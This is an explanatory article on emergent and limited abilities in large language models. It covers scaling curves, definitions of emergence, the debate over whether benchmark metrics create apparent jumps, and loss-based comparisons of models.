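# Emergent and limited abilities in large language models, and how to tell them apart from benchmark results

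## What is meant by an emergent ability and by a limited one

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers often build these models in families of different sizes, with similar designs and training data, and the larger models do better on most tests. Since 2022, "emergent ability" has usually meant an ability that the large models in a family have and the small ones lack. A limited ability is one that works on some versions of a task but fails on others with the same structure.

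Addition is the usual example. In 2020 OpenAI built eight versions of its model GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave each version 2,000 random three-digit sums and accepted only exact answers. Versions below 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, cite this result as a case of abrupt change. Anyone who had tested only the small versions would have concluded that this kind of model can't add.

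The large model had not simply memorized the answers. Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,000 sums in the training text, and the model's mistakes included failing to carry a 1, which is an error made in calculating. But its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit numbers and to under 10% on five-digit numbers. Column addition works the same way for any number of digits, so this drop suggests that the model had not learned to apply the method reliably.

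GPT-3 is an old model, and its arithmetic matters now only as a simple example of two questions that come up with every new model. The first is whether the ability appeared suddenly as models grew, or only seems to have because few model sizes were tested and answers got no partial credit. The second is whether the model learned addition or something narrower that works on short numbers.

An answer to one question settles nothing about the other, since all four combinations occur:

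- **Sudden and limited.** GPT-3's addition, at least as Brown and colleagues scored it.
- **Gradual and limited.** GPT-3's skill at repairing garbled words. It grew fairly smoothly with size, up to 67% for removing stray punctuation from between the letters, yet no version could restore a word spelled backwards. (Reversal is a different rule, so the fit is loose, but most people would find it easier than an anagram.)
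- **Sudden and general.** Small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. They can memorise their training examples first and begin to get unseen sums right only much later, in a jump that researchers call grokking. By then they have an algorithm that covers the whole task.
- **Gradual and general.** The prediction of text itself, which improves by small steps as models grow, across nearly every subject people write about.

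### Loss, compute and the scaling curve

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. The pre-training loss is the average penalty for these predictions:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

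Lower loss is better, and the loss on a token is 1.39 if the model gave the right token a probability of one quarter, 0.69 if it gave it one half, and zero if it was certain.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs.

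A language model's loss falls predictably as training compute increases, a relation researchers call a scaling law. Over a wide range the loss follows a power law, roughly L = a·C^(−b), where C is compute and a and b are constants fitted to the data. This is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. The pattern breaks if model size, data or length of training is too small relative to the others, which Ganguli and colleagues compare to running short of one ingredient in a chemical reaction. The line must also flatten eventually, because text is never perfectly predictable. Within these limits, a developer can predict the loss of a model ten times larger before training it.

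Scores on particular tasks are less predictable. A scaling curve plots such a score against training compute, with one point per model. The models usually answer by few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the parameters stay fixed. The largest GPT-3 model solved 80% of three-digit addition problems when the prompt contained many solved examples, but only 65.5% when it contained one. A scaling curve therefore depends on the prompting method as well as the model family.

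Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) based the standard definition on these curves in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' trend. On the curve, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. They listed many examples and added that an ability's threshold is not fixed, since better data might lower it.

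A model's loss can improve smoothly with scale while its performance on a single task jumps. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. They note that any one task is a tiny part of what the loss averages over. This explains how the two patterns can coexist, but not why performance on a given task should jump.

### Four senses of "emergent"

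The 2022 definition already combines two ideas. Sharpness is how abruptly performance rises as scale, training time or loss changes. Unpredictability means that researchers cannot use measurements on smaller models to forecast when an ability will appear. Wei and colleagues join the two with a "thus", but the inference is weak. Researchers with a good theory could predict exactly where a curve will bend sharply, and a gentle curve could still be hard to forecast if the smaller models' scores are mostly noise.

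Others call an ability emergent if nobody trained the model for it. Wei and colleagues also mention this sense, and researchers have used it for numerical, analogical and legal reasoning. It is very broad. Pre-training trains a model only to predict the next token, so almost everything else the model does would qualify. It is also hard to show that the training text contained no examples of the task.

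The remaining sense is much older. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the word to George Henry Lewes, who wrote about evolution in 1877. Its modern scientific use owes most to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that knowing the laws of the parts is not enough to work out how the whole behaves. Nobody can infer chemistry from physics, for example, even though chemistry obeys physical laws, because each level needs its own concepts. Anderson (1991), in *Is Complexity Physics?*, recalled that the essay had stressed broken symmetry, in which a large collection of simple objects can settle into an order that the forces between them do not share.

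Wei and colleagues cite that essay as the root of their definition. They took from it the idea that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind, but left out the new concepts.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want them back. For them emergence requires coarse-graining, which means that a few summary quantities replace a mass of detail and still predict what the system will do. A fluid is the model case. One could track the position and momentum of every molecule, but an engineer needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, and can forget the molecules. Nothing in this requires a jump. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

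- growth in the number of parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description;
- the system goes through something like a phase transition;
- the system uses compressed internal representations;
- it finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- what it learns on one task serves for others.

Krakauer and colleagues also explain why test scores are poor evidence of emergence. Water molecules are all alike and nobody tuned them, so when they form a wave, the order has come out of simple parts. They call this "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system: training adjusts each parameter separately, using text full of human knowledge, so an impressive answer may only reflect what was in that text. A sudden improvement is also weak evidence. A computer program can fail until its last control loop is added, and nobody would call that change emergence.

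Their best candidate for genuine emergence doesn't involve scaling. OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board. They still hesitate to call this emergence, because a later study described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes the opposite view, arguing that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in the same sense as phenomena in physics or biology, because each artificial neuron does trivial arithmetic from which no one can derive the behaviour of the whole network. This may well be true, but it applies equally to recognising a cat and to every other skill spread across a network's parameters, so it doesn't help distinguish one ability from another. An ability could, however, fail the test that Krakauer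 and colleagues propose. Berti and colleagues turn that test into three checks: whether a simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether interfering with that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether the mechanism predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. Most of the abilities on the 2022 list have never been checked in these ways.

The 2022 definition is still useful. Ganguli and colleagues worry that harmful abilities could appear at scale without warning. That worry depends on how sharply and unpredictably abilities appear, both of which can be measured, and not on what physicists mean by "emergence". "Emergent ability" can therefore keep its 2022 meaning, as long as readers don't take it as a claim about internal organisation.

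### Limited abilities, competence and performance

A model has a limited ability when it performs above chance on a task, but its performance breaks down under changes that leave the task's structure intact. The change may be to the content, such as using less common numbers in an arithmetic problem. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models' accuracy in arithmetic correlates highly with how often the inputs appear in ordinary text. The change may also be to the length. In an extreme case described in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022), researchers trained the model DeBERTa on sums of one to five digits. It got nearly all new sums of those lengths right, but none of the longer ones.

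Longer sums offer more chances for error, so some decline in accuracy is expected. If GPT-3 got each digit right independently and at a constant rate, 80% accuracy on three-digit sums would mean about 93% per digit, which predicts about 69% on five-digit sums. Its actual accuracy on five-digit sums was under 10%, so accumulated errors of this kind don't fully explain the decline.

Perhaps GPT-3 never had a general method, or perhaps it had one and something interfered, such as the irregular way long numbers are split into tokens. Cognitive scientists separate these possibilities by distinguishing performance from competence, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts it to language models. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence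 is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student who cheats on an exam can do well without being competent, while a student who knows the material may panic and do badly.

Language models sometimes pass tests through competence and sometimes through shortcuts. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts that BERT, an early language model, used a shortcut when it had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted a conclusion if all its words occurred in the premise, a rule by which "the dog chased the cat" implies "the cat chased the dog". The shortcut works well until a test includes such pairs. Millière and Rathkopf hold that competence depends on how general and flexible the computation is. A giant table of memorised sums would therefore not count as competence in addition, but a general algorithm would,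 even one that no human uses.

A model may know more about grammar than its answers show. Researchers can ask a model which is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because answering questions about grammar is an extra skill. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes, on similar grounds, treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This works for grammar but less well for problems that take many steps, where a model may fail if it has to answer at once and succeed if it can write out its reasoning first.

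One could excuse any failure by saying that conditions weren't ideal. To prevent this, Millière and Rathkopf count an obstacle as external to the competence only if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its successes. That criterion seems right, but applying it requires some knowledge of what the parts do, which one can't get from a list of right and wrong answers.

### Methods for looking inside a model

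Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers called the token's hidden state. Each layer changes these vectors slightly. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers and 12,288 numbers in each vector. Each layer has many attention heads, which run in parallel and add information from other tokens to a token's vector. For instance, a head at the equals sign of a sum can weigh all the earlier tokens and bring over information from the digits.

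A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states. To find out whether those states encode that a sum needs a carry, the researcher collects them from thousands of sums, labels each "carry" or "no carry", trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the classifier does well, the hidden states contain at least some of that information, though the model may not use it. A powerful classifier might also work out the carry from the digits by itself, so researchers prefer simple ones.

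Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. The researcher runs the model on "43 + 25 =" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "43 + 85 =" and replaces the hidden state at one layer and one token with the saved one. If the answer moves from 128 towards 68, it depends on information carried at that layer and token. Repeating this across layers, tokens and heads shows where the relevant computation happens. A null result is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may serve the same function.

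Representational similarity analysis compares hidden states with one another. For example, a researcher might measure how similar the model's vectors are for every two of the word pairs hot–cold, tall–short, puppy–dog and kitten–cat, and enter the results in a table. A second table holds the values expected if the model grouped the pairs by relation, with high similarity between hot–cold and tall–short and low similarity between hot–cold and puppy–dog. Another table might assume grouping by topic. The correlation between the model's table and each of the others measures how well that property describes the model's grouping. Like probing, the method does not show whether the grouping affects the model's output.

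## Benchmark curves, and what happens when the same answers are scored differently

The first evidence for emergent abilities came from scaling curves. Wei and colleagues trained no models for their 2022 paper. They collected published test results from five model families (OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla) and plotted each model's score against its training compute. Half of their eight main examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests to which many research groups contributed. For each ability they also listed the smallest model that did clearly better than chance. Some of the entries:

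| Ability | Family | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
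| Eight-digit addition, after extra training in writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

These thresholds are less exact than they look. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got only 8% of three-digit sums right, so its entry marks the first clear success, far short of mastery. The thresholds also vary between model families. On BIG-Bench's arithmetic test, LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before its score started to rise. In the last row of the table, a tiny model that learned to write out its working could add eight-digit numbers with less than a hundredth of the compute that GPT-3 needed for three-digit ones. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance, while the largest versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, despite having more parameters and using more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better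 training data, and note that it splits numbers into single digits.

The curves also have large gaps. On MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gopher and Chinchilla scored about 25%, and the next larger versions scored far higher. But the next Gopher model used 43 times as much compute, and the next Chinchilla model 66 times as much. Nobody trained a model in between, so we can't tell from the graph whether scores jumped suddenly or rose steadily.

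### Word in Context

Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets 50%. GPT-3's largest version scored 49.4%. Its developers tried several phrasings of the question without success, and noticed that the model was also weak on other tasks that involve comparing two texts. They suspected that its design was the cause. GPT-3 processes text from left to right and learns only to predict what comes next, whereas some other models process a passage in both directions and learn by filling in gaps. They proposed training one of these other models at GPT-3's size.

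A bigger model of the same kind, PaLM, which also processes text from left to right, was enough to pass the test. Its 62-billion-parameter version used about as much compute as GPT-3 and beat chance by little, if at all, but its 540-billion-parameter version, with roughly nine times the compute, scored clearly above chance. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so model size is the natural explanation for the difference. PaLM therefore showed, within two years, that it would have been a mistake to conclude from GPT-3's score that left-to-right models can't compare word meanings. The original diagnosis was still reasonable, and a two-way model might well have passed the test sooner.

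This is why the 2022 paper mattered to forecasters. A flat curve was evidence only about the model sizes that researchers had tried, although it had looked like evidence of a permanent limit.

### Measuring how abrupt a curve is

BIG-Bench's organisers wanted a number for abruptness, so they devised two scores, whose formulas *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates. Arrange a family's test results y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on in order of model size. Let I be the highest result minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest came from a smaller model than the lowest. Then:

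breakthroughness = I / √median((yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

linearity = I / √mean((yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

Linearity and breakthroughness both divide the total rise in score by the size of a typical step from one model to the next. Linearity uses the root-mean-square step, and breakthroughness uses the median step. One huge step raises the root mean square a lot but barely affects the median, so a curve with a single jump gets a high breakthroughness and a low linearity. Suppose four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, for a total rise of 85. The median step is 10, so breakthroughness is 85/10 = 8.5. The root-mean-square step is about 41, so linearity is about 2.1. If the same models had climbed from 5% to 90% in equal steps, both scores would be 3.

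Breakthroughness depends heavily on how flat the curve is before the jump. If the small models all score exactly zero, as they often do when only a perfect answer counts, the median step can be close to zero, which pushes breakthroughness into the hundreds. On a multiple-choice test with four options and 100 questions, models that guess will differ by about 4 points by chance, so even a jump to 100% would give a breakthroughness of less than 20.

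Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by eye instead. Two of them went through all 210 BIG-Bench tasks and classed 67 as emergent. Many others improved smoothly, and on some, no model beat chance. Analogical reasoning was among the categories with the largest share of emergent tasks, while arithmetic, to their surprise, had a fairly low share. They found no clear rule for which kinds of task would be emergent.

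### Progress beneath a flat accuracy curve

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring contributed to the jumps. If a test accepts only a perfect answer, a model can get steadily closer to it without earning a point. To check this, they took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump and computed the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers, which is the training loss computed only on the answer to a test question. They reasoned that if the loss stayed flat wherever accuracy was flat, small models really weren't improving.

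On all six tasks, the loss fell well before accuracy improved. On three tasks that required a written answer, models with up to 27 billion parameters got almost nothing right, but the larger of these models gave the correct answer a higher probability than the smaller ones did. The loss curves for those three tasks also had an "elbow", where the loss began to fall faster, at about the point where accuracy started to rise sharply. So the scoring accounts for only part of the jump in accuracy.

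On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for both the correct and the wrong options. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models give less extreme probabilities. The loss on the correct options can therefore fall without the model getting any better at the subject. Suppose a small model answers two yes-or-no questions and gives the right option a probability of 0.99 on one and 0.01 on the other. Its accuracy is 50% and its average loss is 2.3. A larger model that gives the right options 0.6 and 0.4 has the same accuracy, but its average loss is only 0.7 because its wrong answer is less confident.

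Accuracy depends on the gap between right and wrong options, and on these tasks the gap opened only at a certain scale, around the point where accuracy rose. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports the same pattern for six other breakthrough tasks. It measured general skill by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on text the models had not seen. Accuracy rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, and for models of 30 and 175 billion parameters the gap started to widen at the same point. On twelve tasks with steady scaling curves, accuracy rose gradually. A falling loss on the correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model was already learning the task before its accuracy rose.

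### How exact scoring can turn a slope into a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about scoring into a mathematical model. They start from the scaling laws. Suppose that the loss per token on a task falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

Since the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, the probability of getting one token right is

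p = exp(−loss(N))

This rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long (L is a length here, not a loss) and that the test accepts only a perfect match. If the model gets each token right independently, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

One could instead count the wrong tokens. The usual measure is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Ignoring additions and deletions, its expected value is

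wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

Accuracy raises p to a power, while the number of wrong tokens changes in proportion to p. For an answer of five tokens, the two look like this:

| Chance of getting a token right (p) | Loss per token | Accuracy (p⁵) | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

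Between the top two rows, the number of wrong tokens falls by one from 3.5, and accuracy rises from almost zero to 3%, which looks flat on a graph. Between the bottom two, the number of wrong tokens falls by only 0.75, but accuracy rises by 44 percentage points.

A small test makes the bottom of the curve look even flatter. A model with p = 0.3 has an accuracy of about 0.2%, so it will get none of 100 questions right nearly four times in five. The researcher then records 0%, the same score as for a model with no ability at the task. The test would need about 1,200 questions to have a 95% chance of showing at least one correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution, and add that researchers usually have few large models, so the steep part of the curve has very few data points.

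Multiple-choice tests also produce jumps, because a model gets a point only if it gives the right option more probability than any other. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the question's score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right one, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. The scoring rule explains a jump on one question, but a whole test jumps only if the model starts getting many questions right at about the same model size, and the rule doesn't explain why that would happen. If the questions differ in difficulty, the model starts getting them right at different sizes, and the total score rises gradually.

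The formula assumes that a model's errors on different tokens are independent and that the error rate is constant along the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues say both assumptions are false. Errors tend to occur together, because a model that can't carry in arithmetic will tend to get several digits wrong, while one that can will tend to get them all right. In the extreme case, where the tokens are all right or all wrong, accuracy would equal p and there would be no sharpening. So the formula probably exaggerates the effect of exact scoring.

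A bigger problem with the power law is that scaling laws describe the loss on text in general, and the loss on sums need not follow the same curve. GPT-3's results suggest that it didn't. Under the formula, accuracy is exp(−L × loss), where L is the length of the answer in tokens. For GPT-3 to jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition, the loss per token on the answers must have fallen by a factor of 11, whatever the value of L. Loss on ordinary text falls by only a modest percentage between the same two model sizes.

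If each answer had three digits, the chance of getting a digit right would have gone from about 43% to 93%. That is a much smaller change than a tenfold rise in accuracy, so exact scoring explains a good part of the jump. But the rise is still fast, and the scaling laws for ordinary text don't account for it. Similarly, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), the discussion requires an underlying scaling law, and it is doubtful that many of the capabilities people care about are smooth functions of token probabilities.

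### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. They had the four GPT-3 versions that OpenAI then offered to the public multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size on answers of four or five digits, but token edit distance improved smoothly on the same answers. The researchers then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was more accurate than chance. As answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, both as the formulas predict.

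This is good evidence that the small models had some ability, but weaker evidence that improvement is smooth, since the four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last step is a 26-fold increase, and almost any four rising points will look smooth if the rise isn't too uneven. Berti and colleagues add that the curves have visible irregularities, and that the paper offers no error bounds or statistical tests for the match between its formulas and the data. They also object that the graph of the larger test switches to a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much room as a rise from 10% to 100%. Accuracy on the longer answers still goes from under 10% to nearly 100% at the last step, but this axis makes the jump look gentle.

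The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under every reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues computed the breakthroughness score, which they call the emergence score, for combinations of task, metric and model family. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. Over 92% of the emergent cases that Wei had labelled by hand used one of two metrics, multiple-choice grade or exact string match.

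The 92% is the best-known number in this debate, but the paper doesn't compare it with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that used the same two metrics. Many of the 39 metrics are specialised, such as several scores for gender bias, and would suit only a handful of tasks. If most tasks used the two common metrics anyway, most emergent cases would fall under them whatever the cause. Berti and colleagues criticise the other count because a combination had to score above 100 to qualify as emergent, and they argue that 20 to 100 might also be reasonable. The rise from 5% to 90% in the earlier example, most of it in one step, scores only 8.5. Their objection doesn't affect the 92%, which comes from the hand-labelled cases.

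Rescoring the same outputs is a more direct check, but Schaeffer and colleagues could do this only for LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-Bench had made available. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. But the check covered only three tasks, by Berti and colleagues' count, and the Brier score has the same weakness as the loss. In the example with two yes-or-no questions, both models get one question right, yet the overconfident model has an average Brier score of 0.49 and the cautious one 0.26, where lower is better. A smooth Brier curve could therefore combine early gains in caution with a later, fairly sudden gain in knowledge.

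For their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create emergence where nobody had reported any, in models that process images. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got bigger. The researchers then scored the same networks by the share of pictures with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the score rose sharply with size. They got the same effect with networks that recognise handwritten digits or characters, by giving credit only if a network got every image in a group right. With groups of ten, a network that gets 90% of images right would get about 35% of groups right, and one that gets 99% of images right would get about 90% of groups right.

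The vision experiments prove that the choice of metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but they can't show that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues draw narrower conclusions than their paper's title suggests. They write that nothing in the paper should be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They claim that some of the reported cases appear to be mirages, and that for a fixed task and model family, a researcher can make a jump appear or disappear by choosing the metric. They accept that other jumps may be genuine, for instance if the power law itself has breaks. Berti and colleagues describe later studies in which jumps remained under continuous metrics.

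They also warn that, with so many curves to look through, a few will jump by chance. This point has received less attention. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and the paper assumes about 40 metrics and 10 model families, which gives about 88,000 combinations (the paper puts it at around a million, which seems to be a slip).

### What edit distance measures

The GPT-3 experiment depends on edit distance being a sensible measure of arithmetic, which Berti and colleagues doubt. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724. If a model answers 2724, its edit distance is 1, an almost perfect score, although the answer is wrong by 7,000. Conversely, if a model answers 9999 for 4513 + 5487, it is wrong by only 1, but turning its answer into the correct 10000 takes five edits, if each digit is a token.

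This objection is only half convincing. The usual way to add four-digit numbers is column by column, and 2724 is right in three of its four columns, so counting one error is a fair measure of how much of the method worked. Numerical distance would be a worse measure, because a model could score well by estimating.

A model can also earn partial credit without learning the method for addition. It can learn that the answer should consist of digits and be about as long as the numbers in the question. It can get the last digit right by looking only at the last digits of the two numbers, and often the first digit by rough estimation. Each of these reduces the edit distance, and none requires carrying. A smooth curve may therefore reflect several easier skills appearing one after another, while the ability to carry across several columns, which separates correct answers from plausible ones, appears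 late and perhaps abruptly. Testing this would require scoring each column separately and comparing sums that need a carry with sums that don't.

Wei and colleagues had tried partial credit in 2022. They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with every metric the benchmark offered, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a model's text shares with a reference answer. The jumps remained, so they concluded that exact scoring was not the whole explanation. But Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU and ROUGE are also sharp, even though they give partial credit, so the 2022 check was weaker than it looked. BLEU multiplies together the scores for matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words, so one zero makes the whole score zero. A three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly can get 0 because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, both BLEU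 and ROUGE fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

### Whether the threshold is real for users

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, answered the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

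Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares emergence to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the athlete gets close to a metre. Many tasks follow this pattern because they need a series of steps to go right, and one mistake early in a chain of reasoning can ruin everything after it. On a task with 20 such steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes correctly 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes correctly 82% of the time. Counting only fully correct solutions therefore captures a real difference between a model that nobody could rely on and one that is usually right.

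The threshold for useful performance can therefore be real even when a smooth metric shows gradual improvement. But a sharp rise in success at the whole task doesn't show that the model itself changed abruptly. The skill behind each step may have improved only a little, with no reorganisation inside the network. Schaeffer and colleagues leave room for real thresholds in usefulness, saying that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences and that they know of no study measuring whether people's judgements of quality have such thresholds.

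Wei also disputes critics' claim that the jumps come from plotting model size on a logarithmic axis. GPT-3's arithmetic performance still spiked between 7 and 13 billion parameters when Wei replotted it on a linear axis. Wei accepts another objection in theory, that the curve would be continuous with enough model sizes because adding one parameter can't turn a model that guesses into a good one. But a continuous curve can stay flat over a wide range of sizes and then rise, so extending the flat part would still give the wrong prediction.

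Wei's best counterexample is that performance on some tasks gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. Exact scoring can't produce this from steady improvement, because p^L always rises when p rises. If accuracy falls, p must have fallen on at least some questions, so something about the model's answers really did get worse before it got better. Wei also points out a large kink in the cross-entropy loss itself on the task of converting the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, which an explanation based only on the metric doesn't account for either.

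### Smooth in hindsight

The rescoring experiments are evidence mainly about how sharply abilities appear, and much less about whether they can be predicted. Schaeffer and colleagues call the smooth curves "predictable", but they drew those curves after they had results for all the models. To test predictability, they would have had to fit a curve to the smaller models, forecast the largest model's score, and compare the forecast with the actual result. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in the sense that the paper doesn't explain which metrics will show a jump or when.

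The formulas suggest that one could forecast a larger model's accuracy by measuring p in small models, extending its curve to the larger size, and raising the result to the power L. But the exponent that sharpens the accuracy curve also magnifies errors in the estimate of p. If the estimate is 0.90 but the true value is 0.95, the forecast accuracy for a five-token answer is 59% and the actual accuracy is 77%. For a 20-token answer, the figures are 12% and 36%. Forecasts for longer tasks therefore need much better estimates of p, and these are usually the tasks people most want to forecast. This is why Schaeffer and colleagues advise forecasters to prefer continuous metrics, or else to use very large tests.

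The forecaster must also know which steps to measure. This is easy for addition, because the digits of the answer can be counted. But as Windows on Theory points out, for many real tasks nobody knows how to break the problem into simpler and predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it.

Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the score people care about, but had seen no substantial evidence that any could. The 2022 paper already included one, cross-entropy loss, but Wei and colleagues could not use it to predict where accuracy would start to rise sharply.

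## Comparing models at equal loss and across repeated training runs

Rescoring answers changes only the vertical axis of a scaling curve. The horizontal axis is usually model size or compute, neither of which measures how much a model has learned. There is also usually only one training run per size, so any point on the curve may partly reflect random variation between runs.

Training results depend partly on luck, because training starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so two runs with different seeds produce different models even with the same design and text. If a model with 1 billion parameters fails a test and one with 7 billion passes, the difference may be due to size, a good seed for the larger model, or a bad seed for the smaller one. Two runs aren't enough to tell which, so one would have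 to train each model several times and see how much the scores vary when only the seed changes.

Tuning makes the comparison even harder. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models with many randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Only 7.9% of the settings came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries a handful of settings at each size will therefore tend to underestimate the smallest models, and the improvement with size will look steeper than it is.

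### Loss as the horizontal axis

Model size is a poor measure of learning because a small model can train on more text, or better text, than a large one. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-13B beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less training compute. Compute is a better measure, but a developer can waste it, for example by training a model too big for the available data. Pre-training loss measures how well a model has learned to predict text, regardless of its size or training compute.

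Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether loss is the better basis for comparing models. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model every 43 billion tokens and evaluated each copy on 12 tests, six in English and six similar ones in Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same mix of text, tokenizer and architecture.

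When scores were plotted against loss, models of all sizes fell on roughly the same curve for each test. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a larger one trained for less time, as long as their losses were equal. When scores were plotted against compute, the three main models followed different curves on most tests.

On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam test), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (school maths problems). On these, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. Only the three long runs provide evidence for this threshold, because the 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four tests.

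Du and colleagues proposed a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If L is the loss and η the threshold, then

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

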